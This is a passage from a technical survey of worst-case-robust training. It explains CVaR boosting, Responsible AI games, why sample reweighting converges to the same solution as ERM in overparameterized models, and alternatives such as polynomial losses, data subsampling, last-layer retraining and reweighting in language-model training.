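$$\max_{\lambda,\rho}\ \Big\{\rho-\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\big(\rho-(1-L_i)\big)_+\Big\}.$$

Substituting $\eta=1-\rho$ turns this into one minus the dual form of CVaR. So an algorithm designed to give a vote a large majority on most samples also minimizes the tail error of a randomized classifier.

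In LPBoost, the cap on the sample weights depends on $\alpha$, so a new $\alpha$ means training new models. Zhai and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm they call α-AdaLPBoost. It takes its sample weights from AdaBoost, an older boosting method that has no cap, and its model probabilities from LPBoost:

1. Give each of the $n$ training samples the weight $1/n$.
2. Train a model to have a low weighted loss, and record which samples it gets wrong.
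3. Multiply the weight of each of those samples by $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is now a fixed step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $T$ models.
5. Choose $\alpha$, and solve the LPBoost problem for the probabilities $\lambda_t$.

Only the last step involves $\alpha$. It is a linear program over a table of right and wrong answers and takes little compute to solve, so the same set of models can be used for every $\alpha$.

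The guarantee assumes that each model has an error of at most $g$ under the weights used to train it. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, drawing the models with equal probability then gives

$$L_i\ \le\ g+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}}\qquad\text{for every training sample } i.$$

If no sample has a loss above this level, neither does the average of any tail, so the same bound holds for CVaR at every $\alpha$. The last step of the algorithm may lower the CVaR at the chosen $\alpha$ further but cannot raise it. The bound holds because a sample that many models get wrong would soon carry most of the weight, and the next models could then keep their weighted error below $g$ only by getting that sample right.

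The bound is loose for practical numbers of models. With 5,000 samples and 100 models, the extra term is about 0.21, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 426. The bound also applies only to the training data, not to new samples.

### Results and the price of randomness

Zhai and colleagues tested the algorithm on COMPAS, CelebA, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last two are collections of small photographs to be sorted into 10 and 100 classes. With 50 or 100 models per ensemble, α-AdaLPBoost had a lower CVaR than ERM at small $\alpha$ and about the same CVaR at large $\alpha$, as in the five-model example. Training 30 models took three to six times as long as ERM, so each took far less time to train than the ERM model.

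Part of the gain would come from almost any ensemble. A random draw from several equally accurate models that make different errors has a lower CVaR than one of them alone, even without any reweighting of the samples. So comparing with single deterministic models doesn't show how much the boosting weights contribute.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks. Better tail performance comes with some loss of accuracy on the majority, and people can exploit a randomized decision by applying repeatedly. If one of five models would wrongly approve an applicant, and each application triggers a new draw, the applicant has an 89% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) likewise note that a classifier that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably fail within a few hundred attempts. They add that it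 seems unfair for the same person to get different answers on different days.

An obvious repair is to fix the random draw for each input. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019) studied how closely a deterministic classifier can approximate a randomized one. Their method for yes-or-no decisions, as Wu and colleagues describe it, uses a hash function to assign each input a pseudo-random threshold, and answers "yes" if the randomized classifier's probability of "yes" exceeds that threshold. The same input always gets the same answer, and the total number of "yes" answers hardly changes.

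Wu and colleagues prove that this method can treat nearly identical people almost as differently as coin flips would. Using a single random threshold for everyone preserves equal treatment of similar people, but makes the overall results depend more on which threshold is drawn. Their own method compromises by using a hash function that tends to give similar inputs the same threshold.

Converting a randomized classifier into a deterministic one loses the gain in CVaR unless it also makes the classifier more accurate. A deterministic classifier's losses are 0 or 1, so its CVaR is $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$, where $e$ is its error rate. If the five-model mixture becomes a deterministic classifier with the same 10% error rate, its CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ goes back to 1. Accuracy on a large group chosen in advance can survive, because the errors still fall on a scattered subset of its members. Whether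 the lost gain matters depends on whether the aim is to serve groups well or to give every individual a fair chance of a correct answer.

### Responsible AI games

*Responsible AI (RAI) Games and Ensembles* (2023), by Yash Gupta, Zhai, Suggala and Ravikumar, later generalized the game by letting the opponent choose from any set $W$ of sample weights. If $W$ contains only equal weights, the game is ERM, and if it contains all possible weights, the game is the one behind classical boosting. The CVaR cap, the $\chi^2$ limit and the group weights of Group DRO give other choices of $W$. Someone who knows only some of the groups can combine two limits by intersecting their sets of weights.

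They give two kinds of algorithm. The first uses repeated play. In each round, the opponent picks the weights that give the previous models the highest loss, subject to a penalty on abrupt changes, and the learner adds the best model for those weights. The second is greedy and adds whichever model lowers the worst-case loss fastest. A Frank–Wolfe variant shrinks the old models' shares at each step to make room for the new one. For the zero-one loss and a suitable penalty, both kinds come within order $\sqrt{\ln n/T}$ of the best possible mixture, the same rate as α-AdaLPBoost.

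The game yields a randomized ensemble, but Gupta and colleagues regard a deterministic one as the real goal, and obtain it by letting the models vote. Their general bound is

$$R_{\text{vote}}\ \le\ \gamma\,R_{\text{random}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{\min_i\max_y \Pr[h(x_i)=y]},$$

where the $R$'s are the worst-case risks over $W$ and $h$ is a model drawn at random. The factor $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of the smallest share of votes that a winning answer gets on any sample. With two classes the winner has at least half the votes, so the vote's risk is at most twice that of the random draw. For the ten loan applicants this is exact, since the risk goes from 0.5 to 1. For the five models it is pessimistic: $\gamma$ is at most 1.25, so the bound allows a risk of 0.25, while the vote makes no errors. With many classes $\gamma$ can be much larger.

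When there are two classes and $W$ contains all possible weights, the vote classifies every training sample correctly if the random draw is right more than half the time on each one.

They also extend the result of Hu and colleagues for unlimited data. With two classes and a broad family of weight sets, predicting the more probable label minimizes the worst-case risk. They state this for all classifiers, including randomized ones, but their proof compares only deterministic classifiers. The restriction matters in the loan example, where the coin flip has half the CVaR of approving everyone at $\alpha=0.4$.

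The experiments used at most five models per ensemble, all starting from one briefly trained ERM model. The groups were combinations of race and gender on COMPAS and the classes themselves on CIFAR. These are the errors on the worst group, in percent:

| Groups known in training | Method | COMPAS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 34.6 | 27.0 | 66.0 |
| None | Single model, $\chi^2$-DRO | 33.7 | 24.7 | 65.9 |
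| None | Frank–Wolfe ensemble, $\chi^2$ | 32.5 | 23.4 | 63.8 |
| Some | Single model, Group DRO | 32.7 | 25.2 | 64.0 |
| Some | Frank–Wolfe ensemble, both limits | 32.3 | 24.0 | 58.9 |
| All | Single model, Group DRO | 32.2 | 21.7 | 57.0 |
| All | Frank–Wolfe ensemble, Group DRO | 32.3 | 20.3 | 52.9 |

The largest gains were on CIFAR-100 when the algorithm was given at least some of the groups, and average error there rose by less than a point. Without group information, the gains over $\chi^2$-DRO were only one or two points, and on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes the single $\chi^2$-DRO model did better than the ensemble (31.7% against 32.6%). AdaBoost, which doesn't limit its weights, did worse than ERM on all the image datasets, with a worst-class error of 72.2% on CIFAR-100.

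These figures are for the random draw and don't test the conversion to a vote. The random draw's error on a group is the average of the models' errors on that group, so the improvements must come from models that are better on the weak groups or that have different weak groups. A vote might do better, because it can also cancel errors within a group.

The theory doesn't explain results with so few models. With five models and CIFAR's 45,000 training images, the extra term in the α-AdaLPBoost bound would be greater than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Model size also mattered. On CIFAR-10, a single ERM network 10 to 15 times larger had a worst-class error of 21.3%, compared with 23.4% for the small ensemble, and a Frank–Wolfe ensemble of the larger networks reached 15.4%. Gupta and colleagues say that establishing an advantage would take more experiments with large overparameterized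 models, which have more parameters than training samples.

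## Why reweighting can end at the same model as ordinary training

An overparameterized model can usually fit every training sample exactly. Every loss is then zero, and so is any weighted average of the losses, so the weighted objective is the same for all perfectly fitting models. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai and colleagues prove that in several such cases the weights don't affect which of these models training reaches.

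They call the methods in question generalized reweighting (GRW). At step $t$, a GRW method gives sample $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$, with all the weights summing to one, and changes the model so as to lower

$$\hat{\mathcal R}_{q^{(t)}}(f)=\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

ERM is the case where every weight stays at $1/n$. Importance weighting uses other fixed weights, and Group DRO changes the weights at each step. According to the theorems, all three have (almost) the same implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to pick a particular solution among the many that fit the data.

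### The argument for linear regression

The simplest theorem concerns a linear model $f(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with more parameters than samples and the squared loss $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ updates the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

The argument then runs as follows:

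1. Each update is a sum of multiples of the inputs $x_i$. The weights change the multiples, but the total movement from the starting point stays in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums.
2. If the inputs are linearly independent (none of them is a sum of multiples of the others), exactly one movement within the span makes the model fit every sample.
3. The training error converges to zero.
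4. Training therefore converges to that one point, whatever the weights were along the way.

Step 3 is an assumption, but Zhai and colleagues prove that it holds if the step size is small enough and each weight converges to a positive value.

Suppose there are two samples, with inputs $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ and labels $1$ and $-1$. Every parameter vector of the form $(1,-1,c)$ fits both. Training starts from zero with step size 1. Both inputs have a zero in the third coordinate, so no update changes the third parameter, and training with any positive fixed weights leads to $(1,-1,0)$.

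The weights do affect how fast the error shrinks. Each step multiplies the remaining error on a sample by $1-q$, where $q$ is its weight. After ten steps, the second sample's error is $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ if its weight is 0.1, but $0.5^{10}\approx0.001$ if its weight is 0.5. If training stops there, the resulting model depends on the weights.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, five zeros and a one, using a linear model with 784 parameters. Under ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO, the training loss went to zero and the three parameter vectors converged to the same point. This confirms the algebra in a case constructed to meet its premises, but the experiment did not use a neural network or measure accuracy on new images. Byrd and Lipton had observed in 2019, in larger-scale experiments, that the effect of importance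 weighting on deep networks fades as training goes on.

### Wide networks, classification and regularization

For neural networks, the proof uses the fact that a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model during training. The inputs of that linear model are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter at the start of training, so the argument about spans applies to it. With the squared loss, the gap between the predictions of the GRW and ERM networks has an upper bound proportional to the width to the power $-1/4$, so making the network sixteen times as wide halves the bound.

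Classification is different because the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, never reaches zero. The margin $m=y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence. Training keeps increasing the margins, so the parameters grow without limit and only their direction can converge. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues prove that they converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible for parameters of a given length.

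The reason is easiest to see for large margins, where the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

which is the loss of an unweighted sample whose margin is smaller by $\ln w$. Even a weight of 29, about what importance weighting gives a blond man in CelebA, is worth only 3.4 units of margin. As the margins grow without limit, a fixed difference of 3.4 stops mattering.

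With regularization, the weights can affect the final model again. An $L_2$ penalty adds $\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta^{(0)}\|^2$ to the objective, which pulls the parameters toward their starting point. In the two-sample example, a penalty of $\mu=0.1$ shrinks each coordinate to $q/(q+0.1)$ of its label. Equal weights then give about $(0.83,-0.83,0)$, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give $(0.9,-0.5,0)$, but neither model fits the data exactly any more.

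Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general for wide networks with the squared loss. If the regularized model's training loss ends below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, apart from a term that vanishes with width. In their MNIST test, the three models still coincided with $\mu=0.1$ but not with $\mu=10$, where the training loss stayed above zero. (The penalties in the two examples aren't comparable, because the effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the inputs.)

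The result for wide networks with the logistic loss is weaker. A GRW network with training loss below $\epsilon$ is guaranteed to give the same answer as a maximum-margin model only where that model's score exceeds a threshold proportional to $(-\log2\epsilon)^{-1/2}$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to one in a million only about halves that threshold. The result also requires the penalty, since without one the parameters grow so large that the linear approximation breaks down. So these theorems don't directly prove that the weights have no effect in the case Byrd and Lipton observed, an unregularized network trained to classify images.

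### How far the premises hold

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that they make two strong assumptions. The model must be linear or extremely wide, and training must go on for long enough. They cite Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, who argue that extremely wide networks are "lazy" and that results about them might not transfer to ordinary networks. Zhai and colleagues reply that studying them has given considerable insight into general networks, which are hard to analyze in any other way.

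A more practical concern is that the limit of long training may tell us little about the models people use, because convergence is so slow. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained only the final layer of a network, which is a linear classifier, and measured how far its direction was from the maximum-margin one. It had not converged after ten times the usual number of steps. The known worst-case rate is $\log\log t/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the error by only about a third.

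In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied training before the limit. They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each, and measured its performance on those same images. Under ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With reweighting, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70.

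They also solved a simplified model of the process exactly. In this model, ERM takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn the distinction between rare classes as the one between common classes, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare class size. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its size lets all the distinctions be learned at nearly the same time, but training still ends at the same point as ERM, so the weights change only the speed of learning, as in the two-sample example.

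Zhai and colleagues concede that early stopping lets reweighting beat ERM on some easy tasks. They argue that it isn't a universal solution, because two large comparisons on more realistic data showed no significant improvement in most cases even with early stopping. That is a fair warning to practitioners, but it rests on an empirical finding that the theorems don't explain. One of the two comparisons was also about domain generalization, where the test data come from environments absent from training, so reweighting the training samples would not be expected to help much. But on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO with tuned regularization and stopping time did far better than ERM on the worst group.

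Most of the theorems also require every weight to stay above zero. In the two-sample example, weights of 1 and 0 lead to $(1,0,0)$, because training never updates the second parameter. This requirement matters for Ravikumar's own methods, because Zhai and colleagues count CVaR and DORO as GRW, yet CVaR gives zero weight to samples outside the tail, and DORO also gives zero weight to the samples with the highest losses.

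The linear regression argument can still apply to CVaR, because it only needs the training error to reach zero, and if CVaR reaches zero, so does every loss. It may not apply to DORO. If the algorithm drops the same samples until the end of training, the model never has to fit them, so its final parameters need not match those of ERM. This is an inference from the premises; the paper does not discuss it.

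### Changing the loss, the margins or the data

In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) keep the overparameterized model and long training but change the shape of the loss. Their polynomially tailed loss falls off like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins $m$, instead of $e^{-m}$. Multiplying this loss by a weight $w$ has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$, and a ratio between margins persists however large they grow.

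For linear classifiers, they prove that the parameters converge in direction to the direction that minimizes $\sum_i w_i/m_i^\alpha$ while classifying every training sample correctly. In the two-sample example with $\alpha=1$, the ratio of the margins is the cube root of the ratio of the weights. If the second sample has eight times the weight of the first, training converges to the direction of $(1,-2,0)$. With the logistic loss, training converges to the direction of $(1,-1,0)$ for any positive weights.

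The cube root also appears in their main theorem, which considers two classes, one $\tau$ times as large as the other. Upweighting the small class by about $\tau^3$, rather than the usual $\tau$, makes the test error go to zero as the dimension and sample size grow in a suitable way. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

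Their experiments used neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover. They trained on pictures of cats and dogs in a ratio of ten to one and on 2% of CelebA, and kept training after reaching 100% training accuracy. With weights, the new loss beat the standard cross-entropy loss on both datasets, by up to 9% in test accuracy. When they stopped training early, cross-entropy improved too, and the new loss was clearly better only on the cats and dogs.

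Zhai and colleagues list such losses as one of three ways forward, and note that their theorem extends the result to weights that change during training but settle at positive values. A second way forward is logit adjustment, which modifies the model's scores inside the loss so that smaller groups end up with larger margins. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the endpoint, for the same reason that a weight doesn't, but multiplying them does. If the loss uses half the second sample's score, training has to give that sample twice the margin of the first.

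The remaining suggestion is to collect or generate more data, or to start from a model pretrained on a large dataset. This follows from the theorems, because the final model depends on the training samples and the starting point. In the regression example, training that starts from $(0,0,0.5)$ ends at $(1,-1,0.5)$.

### Discarding data and retraining the last layer

A cruder remedy is to discard samples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes data selection as a hard form of reweighting, in which discarded samples get a weight of zero. For a maximum-margin classifier, this is very different from using positive weights. Giving a sample a weight of three is like including it three times, which doesn't move the boundary, but removing the samples nearest to the boundary does.

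In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) work out when discarding data helps. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the most extreme samples of the two classes. Suppose the classes are normal distributions centered at $-4$ and $4$ with standard deviation 1, with 10,000 samples from the first and 100 from the second. The largest of the 10,000 samples typically lies 3.85 above its center, and the smallest of the 100 lies 2.5 below its center. The extremes are therefore at about $-0.15$ and $1.5$, which puts the boundary at about 0.67 instead of 0.

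The error rate on the small class is then about 14 times what it would be with a boundary at 0. Cutting the large class to 100 samples moves the boundary back to about the middle. If the data are uniformly distributed, extra samples hardly extend the range, so discarding them makes no difference.

On real images, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a network with ERM and then retrained only its last layer on balanced data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the background is usually misleading in the rare cases, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88%. The method requires group labels to choose which examples to discard.

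Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, retrain a network's last layer on weighted samples, without using group labels in training. Their method, AFR, first trains the network with ERM on 80% of the training data. It then gives each sample in the other 20% a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, with a correction for class size, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Held-out data is important here because a network makes few mistakes on data it has fitted, which leaves little evidence of which groups it neglects. Finally, AFR retrains the last layer with these weights, a penalty for moving away from the old layer, and early stopping. Because of the penalty and early stopping, AFR doesn't meet the premise that training is unregularized and continues to the limit.

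Qiu and colleagues compare its worst-group accuracy, in percent, with published figures for other methods:

| Dataset | ERM | AFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 82.0 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

AFR comes close to Group DRO on two of the four datasets, although it also used group labels in validation to choose its settings. On Waterbirds, the four groups make up 73%, 22%, 4% and 1% of the training images, and at one typical setting AFR gave each group between 15% and 31% of the total weight. On CelebA, AFR's weights could not balance the groups this way because blond women far outnumber blond men and are also hard for the ERM model to classify, so they take most of the extra weight. With group-balanced weights, accuracy on the worst group reached 86%.

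Hill and colleagues tested whether the weights or the retraining helps by varying the group proportions in both stages. Retraining the last layer clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. They conclude that AFR works mainly because its weights implicitly balance the groups, so weights can make a large difference in this setting.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show how the effect fades as models get larger relative to the data. They study a linear classifier with $d$ parameters and $n$ samples, where $\delta=d/n$ is below 1 and a perfect fit is often impossible. For two normally distributed classes and the squared loss, the weight on the rare class that minimizes the worst-class error is

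$$\tilde\rho=\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\Big(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta},$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of the rare and the common class. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4. At $\delta=0.2$ the best weight is 7, and as $\delta$ approaches 0.4 it grows without limit. Beyond that point, no weight makes the two error rates equal. Weights can thus lose some of their power well before the model has as many parameters as samples.

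### Reweighting in language models

Language models are typically pretrained on far more text than they can fit exactly. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens (word fragments), with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. They then repeated the run with the same data but twice the weight on the mathematics loss. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 27.7% to 38.6%, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%.

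They also devised a rule that sets the weights automatically. In training on 240 billion tokens that included some code, the rule raised the average score on five benchmarks by 7.8 points compared with equal weights. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gains on mathematics are large and recur at several training lengths.

This is good evidence that weights can matter when the training error stays above zero. It doesn't support worst-case training, though, because the rule makes each weight proportional to one over the square root of the loss. Mathematics had the lower loss and so got more weight, whereas DRO would have given more weight to the general text. According to *DataFlex* (2026), Sow and colleagues did the opposite, giving larger weights to samples with higher losses, and also found better overall performance.

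*STaR-DRO* (2026) tests Group DRO in fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns a narrower task. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, standard Group DRO had lower validation losses than ordinary fine-tuning. A variant that limits the extra weight on high-loss groups had group losses 34.4% lower on average than standard Group DRO, and lower losses than ordinary fine-tuning on all nine main groups. These results are losses rather than accuracies. The largest model showed the clearest gains, so size alone doesn't cancel the effect of reweighting.
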